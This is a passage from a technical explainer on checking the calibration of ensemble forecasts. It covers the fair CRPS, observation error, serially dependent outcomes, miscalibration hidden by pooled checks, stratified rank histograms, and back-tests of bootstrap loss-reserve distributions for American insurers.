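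Pairing each member with itself adds zeros to the average, so the distance between members is too small. For a calibrated ensemble of n members, this makes the expected score (n + 1)/n times the score of an infinitely large ensemble, the same factor as in the spread–error identity. A 10-member ensemble therefore scores 10% worse than an infinite one from the same model, and a 50-member ensemble 2% worse. The fair CRPS corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different members. In the example, that average is 16/6, or 2.67, and the fair score is 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33°C. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2020) notes that adjusted scores of this kind give unbiased estimates of the effect of ensemble size if the members are exchangeable.

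The CRPS is a strictly proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe, but it is a weak test of spread. For a normal forecast with the correct mean, halving the correct spread worsens the expected score by only 8%, and doubling it worsens the score by 16%. By comparison, halving the spread in the table above cut the coverage of the range from 82% to 54%.

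Researchers therefore also report other measures. In *TORNADO*, Mifsut Benet, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026) forecast fluid flows and other physical systems with neural networks. They report the squared error, the CRPS, a calibration error and the spread-to-error ratio, as well as the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 count as equally bad.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

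A weather forecast can be calibrated and still be uninformative. If the climate were stable, an ensemble made of the temperatures on this date in 50 past years would have a spread-to-error ratio of 1 and a flat rank histogram, even though it ignores the current weather. Forecasters therefore aim for the sharpest forecast (the one with the narrowest spread) that is still calibrated.

Dirkson and Buehner use simulated 50-member ensembles at three forecast ranges, all of them calibrated. The correlation between members is 0.95 at the shortest range, 0.6 at a longer one, and 0 at a range where the starting state no longer affects the forecast. If temperatures on a given date vary with a standard deviation of 5°C, the ensemble spreads are 1.1, 3.2 and 5.0°C. The third ensemble, though calibrated, predicts the temperature no better than a list of past years' temperatures for that date.

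For a calibrated normal forecast with many members, the expected CRPS is 0.56 times the spread, so the three ensembles score 0.63, 1.8 and 2.8°C. Among such forecasts, the CRPS favours the sharpest. In practice, no ensemble is perfectly calibrated, and a gain in sharpness can offset a loss of calibration in the score. The CRPS penalises a wrong spread so lightly that a forecaster who relies on it alone may accept more miscalibration than a user would want.

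### Errors in the reference data

All these checks compare forecasts with measurements, which never give the true outcome exactly. Some errors come from instruments such as thermometers, and others from the difference in scale between a station and a grid box, which affected the wind scores in the previous section. If these errors are independent of the forecast, they add their variance to the squared error and make the ensemble look under-dispersed.

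Observation error inflates the measured forecast error, so a calibrated ensemble can appear to have too little spread. For example, if the observation error is 0.5°C, a large calibrated ensemble with a spread of 2°C five days ahead has a ratio of spread to measured error of 0.97, close to the ideal value of 1. A few hours ahead, when the spread is 0.5°C, the ratio is 0.71. To correct for this, the tester can subtract the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error before comparing it with the spread. For a rank histogram, the tester can add a random observation error to every member before sorting. Both corrections require a good estimate of the observation error.

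Testers often compare ensembles with a gridded reconstruction of the weather instead of separate measurements. An analysis is a weather centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at one time, made by data assimilation. A reanalysis applies one fixed assimilation system to decades of past observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, is the standard reference for learned weather models.

Whether an ensemble's spread appears to match its error can depend on the reference used to measure the error. Almeida and colleagues report a spread-to-error ratio of 1.97 for ECMWF's day-one forecasts of near-surface temperature, compared with ERA5. The ratios were different when the reference was ECMWF's own operational analysis, especially at short range. From day three, the ratios against ERA5 were within a few percent of 1 for every variable except near-surface temperature.

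Independent errors in ERA5 would push the ratio below 1, so they cannot explain a value of 1.97. The ensemble may have had too much spread, as some ECMWF forecasts do in their first days. The forecast and the reference may also share errors, because ECMWF makes both with versions of the same model and from many of the same observations. If the forecast error is 1.0°C, the reference error is 0.8°C and the correlation between them is 0.8, the measured squared error is 1.00 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The measured error is then 0.6°C, and a calibrated ensemble with a spread of 1.0°C gets a ratio of 1.7. The same problem can occur when an ensemble is scored against its own centre's analysis.

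The reference data used to check an ensemble's spread can also be wrong in places. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) used GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to find faulty ERA5 temperatures in a region that includes Addis Ababa. At Addis Ababa, larger errors were more common when the spread of ERA5's own ensemble was large, but the increase in spread was too small to identify the faulty dates by itself.

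### Outcomes that are not independent

A check based on 1,000 forecasts may provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent forecasts would, because the forecasts can overlap. If forecasters issue a ten-day forecast every day, today's and tomorrow's forecasts cover nine of the same days, and a storm on one of those days that neither predicted will make both wrong. Among 1,000 such forecasts, at most 100 cover periods that do not overlap.

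*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) shows that the standard test for a flat rank histogram can reject a calibrated ensemble when outcomes are correlated over time. It uses a simulated series, in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and seven-member forecasts that are calibrated by construction. For 100 forecasts made ten steps ahead, the rank histogram was visibly uneven. The test, which assumes independent outcomes, gave a p-value of 0.0019, meaning that if the outcomes were independent, a calibrated ensemble would produce a histogram at least this uneven only about once in 500 tries.

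The paper also shows how to correct the test. If an ensemble is calibrated and the forecaster knows all earlier outcomes, the ranks of two forecasts L steps ahead are independent once the forecasts are at least L steps apart. The tester therefore only has to estimate the correlations over shorter gaps and allow for them. This correction raised the p-value to 0.72. In 1,000 repetitions with 400 forecasts each, the corrected test gave p-values with the right distribution, while the standard test rejected the calibrated ensemble too often.

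Dependence sometimes matters less. When the paper applied both tests to 300 forecasts of a simulated fluid, made 20 time units ahead, the p-values were 0.33 with the correction and 0.27 without it. *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* adds that correlation in time does not distort the histogram on average, but makes it vary more from sample to sample. It recommends showing that variation on the histogram.

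Outcomes can also depend on each other across space. Neighbouring grid boxes have nearly the same weather, so a global map with thousands of boxes does not provide thousands of independent tests. Insurers face a similar problem when one bad year affects many of their forecasts at once.

Almeida and colleagues accounted for dependence across both space and time when they tested 337 start dates from 2018. They first reduced each global map to one score, which removes the dependence across space. To estimate the uncertainty of the average score, they resampled blocks of consecutive dates instead of single dates, using longer blocks when successive scores were more alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive scores, their rule gives blocks of nine dates, so the 337 dates form only about 37 blocks.

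Correlation between outcomes can make a coverage check much less precise. The range of a 10-member ensemble should contain 82% of outcomes. With 100 independent outcomes, the standard error of the measured share is about 4 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 65% is clear evidence that the ensemble is too narrow. If the 100 outcomes are correlated and carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error is about 12 points, and 65% is no longer clear evidence.

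## Can an ensemble pass the usual checks and still be miscalibrated?

The rank histogram and the spread–error comparison both pool all the forecasts, so errors in opposite directions on different days can cancel and give a nearly perfect result. A longer record makes both checks more precise, but it does not help detect these errors.

### Errors that cancel

In 2001 the meteorologist Thomas Hamill published an example of miscalibrated forecasts that pass the usual checks, which Gneiting and colleagues restate with numbers. A master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. Suppose a calibrated forecast would have a spread of 2°C. Two of the students produce forecasts with this spread, but one is always 1°C too warm and the other always 1°C too cold. The third student's forecasts are centred correctly but have a spread of 2.6°C. The table shows where the outcomes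 fall relative to each student's nominal 90% interval.

| Student | Below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C too warm | 12.6% | 85.8% | 1.6% |
| 1°C too cold | 1.6% | 85.8% | 12.6% |
| Spread too wide | 1.6% | 96.8% | 1.6% |
| All three together | 5.3% | 89.4% | 5.3% |

None of the students is calibrated, but the pooled forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Their ratio of spread to error is 1.03, and the share of outcomes below any forecast percentile is within 0.32 percentage points of the correct share. Even with 10,000 independent forecasts, the standard error of such a share can be as large as 0.5 points, so a tester would probably miss the difference.

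Gneiting and colleagues also describe an "unfocused" forecaster who passes both checks exactly. This forecaster knows the right distribution each day but mixes it half and half with a copy shifted by 2°C, up or down at random. The centre of the forecast is therefore always 1°C off, which raises the mean squared error from 4 to 5°C². The mixing also raises the forecast variance from 4 to 5°C², so spread and error still match. The rank histogram is also flat.

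### Three conditions and one equation

The previous section gave three conditions for an outcome to be exchangeable with the members: equal means, equal variances and equal covariances. When the variances are equal, equal covariances mean that the correlation between two members, r, equals the correlation between a member and the outcome, R. These variances cover the whole record, so they measure how much a member's forecasts vary across days. Meteorologists call this the climatological variance, and it is usually much larger than the squared spread on any one day.

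Dirkson and Buehner work out what happens to the spread–error identity when the conditions fail. On average,

squared spread − squared error = −(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ

where the squared spread includes the factor (n + 1)/n. Here Δμ is the members' mean minus the outcome's mean, and Δσ² is a member's variance minus the outcome's. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the outcome. All three are zero for an exchangeable ensemble, but many other combinations also make the right-hand side zero. For example, if a forecaster widens the spread to make up for a constant bias, Δσ² cancels (Δμ)². Subtracting the bias first exposes this fault, but it does not help when Δσ² equals 2ΔΣ.

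The unfocused forecaster is an example of that second kind. All members share its daily 1°C error, which has a variance of 1°C², so the error adds 1°C² both to the covariance between members and to each member's variance. The extra spread adds another 1°C² to each member's variance, making it too large by 2°C².

### A worked case

Take a large, unbiased ensemble, and measure variance in units that make the outcome's variance 1. Each member has a variance of 1.44, and so a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation is 0.70 between members and 0.657 between a member and the outcome. Then:

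- covariance between members = 0.70 × 1.44 = 1.008
- covariance between a member and the outcome = 0.657 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.788
- squared spread = 1.44 − 1.008 = 0.432
- mean squared error = 1 + 1.008 − 2 × 0.788 = 0.432

The spread matches the error exactly. If all the variables are jointly normal, the rank histogram is also flat, because the outcome scatters around the ensemble mean as widely as the members do.

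The forecast errors still depend on the forecast. The ensemble mean has a variance of 1.008, but its covariance with the outcome is only 0.788. A regression of the outcome on the ensemble mean therefore has a slope of 0.788/1.008 = 0.78, so when the ensemble mean departs from normal, the outcome departs only 78% as far on average. The best correction shrinks the ensemble mean's departures from normal by about 22%. The error variance after this correction is 1 − 0.788²/1.008 = 0.384, so the spread should also be about 6% smaller.

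Suppose temperatures on a given date have a standard deviation of 5°C, and the ensemble mean is 10°C above normal. The ensemble's spread is 3.3°C, so it gives a 50% chance of a temperature more than 10°C above normal. The correct forecast is centred at 7.8°C above normal with a spread of 3.1°C, which makes the chance 24%. Over the whole record, the ensemble's 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time, but the figure is 84% on days like this one and 92% on days when the ensemble mean is near normal.

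Dirkson and Buehner simulated a more extreme version with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. The members had four times the variance of the outcome, and the correlation was 0.83 between members and 0.90 between a member and the outcome. The rank histogram was flat, even though on days with unusual forecasts the outcome usually fell among the members closest to normal. When the members varied too little, the outcome on those days fell among the most extreme members, and the histogram was again flat. The part of the CRPS that measures calibration was also close to zero in such cases.

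A reliability diagram did show the fault. It groups forecasts by their probability for an event and compares that probability with how often the event happened. A diagram for "warmer than normal" cannot show a variance error, because multiplying every anomaly by the same positive number never moves a member from one side of normal to the other. A diagram for a rare event can show it, and in the simulation with too much variance the members forecast extreme heat far too often.

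### How adding spread can be the wrong repair

Dirkson and Buehner show that adding spread can be the wrong response when an ensemble's spread is smaller than its error. Forecasters usually conclude that such an ensemble is under-dispersed and add spread. In Dirkson and Buehner's example, members vary twice as much as the outcome, and both correlations are 0.9. The table gives the results for a large ensemble when the outcome has a standard deviation of 5°C.

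| | Original | Noise added to every member | Every anomaly halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a member over the record | 10°C | 10.7°C | 5°C |
| Spread | 3.2°C | 5.0°C | 1.6°C |
| Typical error of the ensemble mean | 5.0°C | 5.0°C | 1.6°C |
| Correlation between members | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between a member and the outcome | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rank histogram | U-shaped | Flat | Flat |
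| Average CRPS | 2.9°C | 2.8°C | 0.9°C |

The right correction halves the original ensemble's spread, even though the ensemble looks under-dispersed. The ensemble's error is large because its mean departs from normal by twice as much as it should. Adding noise leaves that error in place, makes each member a worse forecast, and exaggerates the frequency of extremes a little more. It does improve the CRPS slightly, because the CRPS penalises a wrongly centred forecast less when its spread is wider. The main harm is that both standard checks now pass, so nobody has a reason to look for the much better correction.

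When Dirkson and Buehner varied the members' variance and correlations widely, the spread always needed to shrink if it was larger than the error. A spread smaller than the error reliably justified adding spread only if the members had the right climatological variance, or if they varied too little and also predicted each other better than they predicted the outcome.

### An example from an operational system

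Dirkson and Buehner, of Canada's environment department, looked for this pattern in the department's 20-member global ensemble. They compared five-day forecasts of temperature about 750 metres above sea level, from 12 July to 12 September, with the department's own analysis.

Over much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied much more than the analysis, but a term equal to twice the covariance error cancelled the excess. With the average bias removed, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the forecasts still gave too high a probability to temperatures above the 95th percentile. On days with unusual forecasts, the analysis often fell among the members closest to normal, as in the simulations. The same cancellation occurred off the coast of British Columbia and in parts of Canada west of Greenland.

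This shows that the pattern can occur in a working system, but it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. The record covers two months of one summer and contains at most 13 non-overlapping five-day periods. The reference is also an analysis from the same centre, although at a five-day range its errors are small compared with those of the forecast.

### Three statistics instead of one

Dirkson and Buehner propose checking the three conditions separately, at each location and forecast range:

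- Mean bias: the members' mean minus the observations' mean.
- Variance bias: the members' climatological variance minus that of the observations, after subtracting the variance of the observation error.
- Predictability bias: the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the outcome, also corrected for observation error.

In the worked case, these are 0, +0.44 and +0.04. For the ensemble in the table, they are 0, +3 and 0 in the same units, which suggests that its members vary too much. After adding noise they are 0, +3.6 and −0.06, so the noise made the ensemble worse by this diagnostic. A negative predictability bias means that members predict the outcome better than they predict each other, as happens in some seasonal forecasts.

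A forecaster could also keep the spread–error comparison and add checks of the mean and the climatological variance. If the ensemble passes all three, the covariances must match too. Dirkson and Buehner prefer their own statistics because comparing spread with error encourages people to blame every fault on the spread.

*On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* recommends a related check, the quantile–quantile plot, which plots one member's sorted forecasts over the whole record against the sorted outcomes. Points on the diagonal mean that the two distributions match, and points on a straight line with another slope mean that their variances differ. Unlike the three statistics, the plot also reveals differences in the tails. The paper applied it to 19 years of 48-hour forecasts for 90 American weather stations. At some stations, the forecasts were biased or varied by the wrong amount,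 and at others their tails were too light or too heavy.

The three statistics describe the joint distribution completely only if it is normal, and they need enough independent outcomes to be estimated reliably. In the worked case, the slope of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.62 divided by the square root of the number of outcomes, so the gap between 0.78 and 1 reaches two standard errors at about 32 independent outcomes. With 13, the gap would be 1.3 standard errors, too small to establish the fault at one location.

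### Checking subsets of the forecasts

Checks of means, variances and correlations can miss faults that occur only in certain conditions. A tester who suspects such a fault can divide the forecasts into groups, or strata, and draw a rank histogram for each. If the ensemble is calibrated and the groups are chosen properly, every histogram should be flat apart from chance variation.

Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, tested ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts at six European stations over four winters. At Beauvais in France, the ordinary rank histogram looked flat, with a p-value of about 23%. When they divided the record into cold, moderate and warm conditions, the p-value fell to about 1%, and the forecasts appeared too cold in warm conditions. At Slatina in Romania, the ordinary histogram was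 U-shaped. Dividing the record by wind speed showed that forecasts were too cold in light winds and slightly too warm otherwise, so opposite biases caused at least part of the U shape.

The result depends on the grouping. When Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue grouped the Beauvais forecasts by wind speed, the p-value was 15%. They tried two groupings at each station, so a single p-value of 1% is only moderate evidence of a fault.

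*Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) showed that a calibrated ensemble can look faulty when cases are grouped by a property of the ensemble itself. If a tester selects days with a high ensemble mean, some of these days are included only because the members happened to be too high, so the outcome tends to rank low. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue avoid this problem by grouping on other information known when the forecast is made, such as a separate wind forecast, or on the average of the members and the outcome together, which treats them all alike.

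Grouping by the outcome alone is also misleading. On the hottest days, even a perfect forecaster's predictions are usually too cool. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) offers an alternative for people who care mainly about extremes. For days above 35°C, for example, the tester keeps only the part of each forecast distribution above 35°C, rescales it to a total probability of 1, and finds where the outcome falls within it. Calibrated forecasts pass this test for any threshold, but only days above the threshold supply evidence.

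### What conditional checks cost

A 50-member ensemble leaves 51 gaps where an observation can fall, so the rank histograms for three strata contain 153 counts in total. The ranks of overlapping forecasts are correlated, so a valid test must estimate more than 11,000 covariances between these counts. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue had 361 forecasts per station, equivalent to roughly 72 independent ones. They therefore reduced each histogram to two numbers, one for its tilt and one for its U-shape, which left 21 variances and covariances to estimate. The test may miss faults that produce other shapes.

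The strictest standard is auto-calibration, which requires that outcomes follow the forecast distribution across all occasions with that same forecast. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) proves that this implies both a flat histogram of the probability integral transform and a match between the overall distributions of forecasts and outcomes. Neither of these implies the other. For yes-or-no events, auto-calibration and a flat histogram are equivalent. For a quantity such as temperature, the same forecast distribution almost never occurs twice, so testers have too few cases to compare.

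*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes the usual compromise of testing weaker conditions that every auto-calibrated forecast must meet. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) ranks several of them. Threshold calibration, for example, requires that when forecasts give a 30% chance of temperatures below 20°C, such temperatures occur 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability and threshold. This is stricter than requiring a flat histogram, at least for smooth distributions, and a reliability diagram tests it one threshold at a time.

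Comparing error with spread group by group, as in the previous section, is also a conditional check. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) applied it to ECMWF winter forecasts of pressure patterns 14 to 46 days ahead, using ten groups. Error rose with spread in northern Europe, as it should, but in eastern Canada the spread gave almost no information about the error, even with 100 members.

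Rupp and colleagues attribute the Canadian result mainly to the atmosphere, because the true uncertainty there changes little from one forecast to the next, so chance differences between members account for most of the variation in spread. They had 568 forecasts with 50 members but only 181 with 100. Averaging over time reduced the sampling error enough for 10-member ensembles to do about as well as larger ones, but it also removed information about individual days.

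## Why do ensembles come out too narrow?

An ensemble can look too narrow because its centre is wrong, as the previous section showed, but often its spread really is too small. This has four common causes. The forecaster may leave out a source of uncertainty. The model may be wrong in a way that no parameter value can correct. A shock may move many outcomes in the same direction at once. A small ensemble may also lose spread through its own calculations.

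### Omitted uncertainty and model error

Plug-in forecasts are too narrow because they leave out parameter uncertainty. Leaving out any other independent source of error also makes an ensemble too narrow. If the omitted sources have as much variance as the included ones, a nominal 90% interval contains only 76% of outcomes.

Model error is harder to avoid because it may not show in the data. Suppose the true relation behind the ten points in section 2 bends slightly upwards from a straight line, by 0.02 times the squared distance from t = 5.5. Within the data, the bend makes the fitted line wrong by at most about 0.24, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The curvature estimated from these points has a standard error of 0.044, more than twice the curvature itself, so the forecaster cannot detect the bend.

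At t = 15, however, the line is too low by 1.64 on average. The full ensemble, which includes both parameter draws and outcome noise, still has a spread of 1.48. Its nominal 90% interval contains about 70% of outcomes, and its ratio of spread to error is 0.67.

### Forecasting insurance claims

Several of these causes appear in insurance, and insurers keep records long enough to check. Insurers pay for some accidents years after they happen, so they must hold reserves for unpaid claims. According to a 2010 study by the rating agency A. M. Best, inadequate reserves were the most common reason regulators intervened in American non-life insurers, accounting for about 40% of cases over 41 years.

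Actuaries arrange past payments in a run-off triangle, with a row for each accident year and a column for each year of payment. The table shows the last four rows of a ten-year triangle for one insurer's homeowners' cover at the end of 2000. It comes from *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap of the Paid Chain-Ladder Model* by Leong, Wang and Chen, who rescaled the amounts to disguise the company. Each entry is the total paid so far, in millions of dollars.

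| Accident year | By end of year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 72 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1998 | 71 | 101 | 106 | |
| 1999 | 71 | 96 | | |
| 2000 | 62 | | | |

The chain-ladder method is the standard way to fill the empty cells. Over all ten years, total payments grew by a factor of 1.32 from the first year to the second, then by 1.04, 1.02, 1.02 and 1.01, with almost no growth after that. Multiplying 62 by these factors gives about 89, so the insurer should expect to pay another 27 for accidents in 2000.

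### The bootstrap of England and Verrall

In 2002 England and Verrall published a bootstrap that turns this single figure into a distribution. A 2007 survey of British actuaries found it to be the most popular method for the purpose. It adapts Efron's bootstrap for fitted curves, and Leong and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Calculate the growth factors from the triangle.
2. Start from the latest total in each row and divide backwards by the factors. This gives a fitted triangle, which shows what the insurer would have paid if every accident year had followed the average pattern. For accidents in 1995, the fitted first-year payment is 78, but the insurer actually paid 68.
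3. Subtract each fitted payment from the actual one and divide by the square root of the fitted payment, because larger payments vary more. The 1995 residual is (68 − 78)/√78, or about −1.1.
4. Multiply all residuals by √(55/36), or 1.24. The model has 19 parameters (ten accident years and nine growth factors) and only 55 data points, so it fits the data too closely and leaves residuals that are too small.
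5. Give each cell a residual drawn at random from the whole set, with repeats allowed, and build an imitation triangle. In one round, the 1995 cell drew −0.47, so its payment became 78 − 0.47 × √78, or 74.
6. Recalculate the growth factors from the imitation triangle and project its empty cells. In the same round, the first factor changed from 1.32 to 1.31.
7. Replace each projected payment with a random draw from a gamma distribution. Its mean is the projected payment, and its variance is that payment times a constant estimated from the residuals, here 0.669. A projected payment of 21 became 18.
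8. Add up the future payments to get one member, and repeat steps 5 to 8 10,000 times.

Steps 5 and 6 represent parameter uncertainty and step 7 adds outcome noise, so the method includes both parts of the predictive variance.

The bootstrap works fairly well when its assumptions hold. Working parties of British actuaries tested it in 2007 and 2008 on simulated data that met every assumption. According to Shapland (2019), in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models*, outcomes exceeded the bootstrap's 99th percentile 2.6% of the time, instead of 1%. If the errors were normally distributed, their actual spread would be about 1.2 times the stated spread.

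### The back-test on American insurers

American insurers file their triangles with regulators every year, so later filings show what they eventually paid. Leong and colleagues used filings from 1989 to 2009 for up to 100 of the largest company groups in each type of insurance. For each company and year, they ran the bootstrap on the data available at the time, then found where the later payments for the newest accident year fell in the forecast distribution.

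For the insurer in the table, later payments for accidents in 2000 came to 38, which was the 91st percentile of its forecast. Most other companies had the same experience that year. The results for homeowners' cover were:

| Forecasts made at the end of | Number of forecasts | Outcomes below the 10th percentile | Outcomes above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 76 | 45 (59%) | |
| 2000 | 75 | | 46 (61%) |
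| All years, 1989 to 2002 | 1,038 | about 30% | about 20% |

A calibrated forecast would have 10% of outcomes in each tail, but over the whole period half the outcomes fell outside the 80% interval. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, their spread was 1.9 times the stated spread. The flaw in the simulated tests is too small to explain the difference.

The method also failed in most of the other six types of insurance. For private car insurance and medical liability, its forecasts were mainly too high. Using a triangle that included claims staff's estimates of future payments did not solve the problem for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. Adding ten earlier accident years to the homeowners' triangles widened some distributions and narrowed others.

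The 1,038 homeowners' forecasts are far from independent. If each of the 75 companies in 2000 had an independent 10% chance of exceeding its 90th percentile, about 7 or 8 would have done so, with a standard deviation of 2.6, but 46 did. The sample is therefore closer to 14 independent observations, one per year, than to 1,038. Slow-paying types of insurance provide even less evidence, because the payment periods of successive accident years overlap. Fourteen years is enough to show that the bootstrap missed something large, but too few to measure the tails precisely.

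Shapland repeated the exercise with 30,707 sets of triangles from 1,679 companies, covering 16 types of insurance. All eight models he tested gave distributions that were too narrow. His forecasts span only nine years, from 1996 to 2004, so his much larger sample adds companies and types of insurance but not years.

### Shocks that many insurers share

Leong and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that the bootstrap measures only independent risk, which is the chance variation in each company's claims. They say it leaves out systemic risk, which comes from changes that affect many claims at once, such as a rise in inflation or a new law on damages.

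The model has a separate level for each accident year and a separate factor for each payment year, so its parameters can absorb much of the effect of any past shocks in the triangle. The residuals are then mostly random noise, and the bootstrap draws only from the residuals. It also draws each one separately, so any shock left in them would be scattered across the imitation triangle.

Shared shocks matter even more when many forecasts are added up. Suppose an insurer's reserve forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of the reserve, and a shared shock adds another error with a standard deviation of 15%. The total error is √(10² + 15²), or about 18%, so an ensemble that omits the shock and has a spread of 10% is too narrow by nearly half. For the combined reserve of 100 similar insurers, the independent errors mostly cancel, leaving about 1%, but the shared error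 remains 15%. An ensemble that treated the insurers as independent would have a spread of 1% and a typical error of about 15%.

Shapland accepts part of this explanation but argues that some of the shared error comes from the method. The chain-ladder method multiplies the first year's payments by a fixed factor, so an unusually low first year gives a low forecast, and the simulated noise shrinks with it. The insurer in the table fits this account. Its first-year payment for 2000 was the lowest of the ten, and its later payments were about 40% higher than the forecast of 27. If something delays first-year payments for many insurers at once, all their forecasts will be too low, and this model error will look like an outside shock.

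### Two remedies

Leong and colleagues propose two ways to correct the distributions. One uses a benchmark distribution of systemic risk. For each company and year, they divided the amount the company eventually paid by the mean of its bootstrap forecast. They fitted a gamma distribution to these ratios for each type of insurance. The distribution for homeowners' cover has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 19%. The forecaster multiplies each bootstrap member by a random draw from the distribution, so a draw of 1.13 turns a simulated reserve of 28 into 31.6.

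With this adjustment, the outcomes' percentiles were spread evenly, but this is weak evidence because the test used the same outcomes as the fit. Each ratio includes the company's own chance variation as well as the shared shock, so multiplying the bootstrap members by it counts some of that variation twice. If each company draws separately, the adjustment can correct the spread for one insurer but not for a total across many, so a regulator adding up reserves would have to apply the same draw to all companies.

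Their other method uses the Wang transform, a formula for shifting a probability distribution. It has three steps:

1. Widen each distribution by stretching its members' distances from the median, especially in the tails.
2. Give each company a number β (beta) between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently its errors have had the same direction as the industry's.
3. Shift the distribution with the formula F₂(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F₁(x)) + βλ). F₁(x) is the widened distribution's probability of a reserve at or below x, F₂(x) is the new probability, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and λ (lambda) is the size of the industry's shift in that year.

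For example, a reserve at the 91st percentile of F₁ corresponds to 1.34 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. If β is 0.6 and λ is −1.5, the formula subtracts 0.9, leaving 0.44, which puts the same reserve at the 67th percentile. A negative λ moves the whole distribution towards higher reserves.

Leong and colleagues chose each year's λ to make the percentiles as even as possible, which they could do only because they already knew the outcomes. Shapland objects that an actuary setting reserves today would have to guess the current stage of the industry's cycle. The objection is serious because λ changes sign over the cycle, and a wrong guess would make the forecast worse. He also argues that λ increases the variance in the wrong years. He seems to have misread the method, because λ moves the centre of the distribution, while the widening in step 1 follows the same formula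 every year.

Shapland prefers benchmarks for the width of the distribution, based on past outcomes from many companies and models, and leaves the actuary to correct the centre.

### Is the spread wrong, or the centre?

Meyers (2019), in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, tested reserving methods on 200 triangles, 50 each from commercial car insurance, personal car insurance, workers' compensation and other liability. The triangles ended in 1997, and he took the outcomes from later filings. He measured the largest gap between the distribution of the outcomes' percentiles in the predicted distributions and a uniform distribution. With 200 triangles, a gap of more than 9.6 percentage points is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level.

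He used paid data, which contain only payments, and incurred data, which also include claims staff's estimates of what the insurer still owes on known claims. The Mack model, another widely used version of the chain ladder, calculates the standard error of the reserve with formulas instead of simulation.

| Model | Data | Largest gap (points) | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of England and Verrall | Paid | 24.1 | Forecasts too high |
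| Mack | Paid | 23.1 | Forecasts too high |
| Mack | Incurred | 15.4 | Spread too small |
| Meyers's model with changing settlement speed | Paid | 3.1 | None found |
| Meyers's model with correlated accident years | Incurred | 10.8 | Spread still slightly too small |

The model for paid data allows the speed at which insurers settle claims to change over time. Suppose an insurer used to pay half of its claims in the first year, so the growth factor to the final total is 2. If it now pays 60% in the first year and the true total is 100, the chain ladder forecasts 60 × 2 = 120. Bootstrap members will scatter around 120, and their spread will not show that the centre is 20% too high. Meyers found that such speedups were fairly common among the 200 triangles.

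For the incurred data, Meyers let each accident year's payments depend partly on how far the previous year's payments were above or below their expected value. The correlation was positive for the great majority of triangles and usually widened the forecast. Meyers built and tested his models on the same 200 triangles, so, as he says, their success still needs to be confirmed on other years.

Van Oirbeek and Verdonck's calculations showed that the bootstrap's spread includes all of the uncertainty about how many claims each accident year will eventually produce. They had suspected that it left some out, which would have made the ensemble too narrow.

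Suppose an insurer has received 700 claims from one accident year, and past patterns show that 70% of claims arrive by this stage, so it should expect 300 more. If the insurer knew the year's underlying rate of claims, the variance of the remaining number would be 300. But it has to estimate the rate from the 700 claims, which adds a variance of 700 × 0.3²/0.7², or 129. The total variance is then 429, and the spread is 20.7. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck proved that the bootstrap produces this extra 129, to a first approximation, when it redraws the latest entry in each row. Refitting the growth factors adds the uncertainty about the payment pattern.

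They confirmed this with simulated claim counts. If the bootstrap had left out the uncertainty in question, its 95% intervals would have covered only 86.4% of outcomes when accident years differed most. The actual coverage was between 93.6% and 96.4% in every setting they tested.

Coverage did fall when the bootstrap's assumption about variance was wrong, which is another case of model error. The bootstrap assumes that a payment's variance is proportional to its expected size. When Van Oirbeek and Verdonck simulated payments whose variance grew with the square of the accident year's size, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 92.2% to 82.1% as the accident years became more unequal in size.

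For the real paid data, they accept Meyers's conclusion that the forecast's centre is wrong, not its spread. This is largely compatible with Leong and colleagues' finding, despite the apparent contradiction. When a shared shock makes one year's forecasts too high and another's too low, testing a single year shows a wrong centre, while pooling the years shows too many outcomes in both tails, which makes the ensemble look too narrow. Meyers's data all come from one year-end, so they cannot separate a lasting bias from a temporary one.

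Leong and colleagues' longer record helps with this. Their forecasts were too high over the whole period for personal car insurance, which is also where the bootstrap did worst in Meyers's test. The bias there is probably lasting, so the remedy is to lower the forecast. For homeowners' insurance, the errors changed direction between 1996 and 2000. No one could have known the direction in advance, so the remedy is a wider distribution.

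### Small ensembles that lose their own spread

A forecast system's own calculations can also make its ensemble too narrow. An ensemble Kalman filter, a data assimilation method, estimates the short forecast's error variance, B, from the members. It weights each observation by K = B/(B + R), as in section 4, then adjusts the members and runs them forward to the next observation, so each round starts with the spread left by the last.

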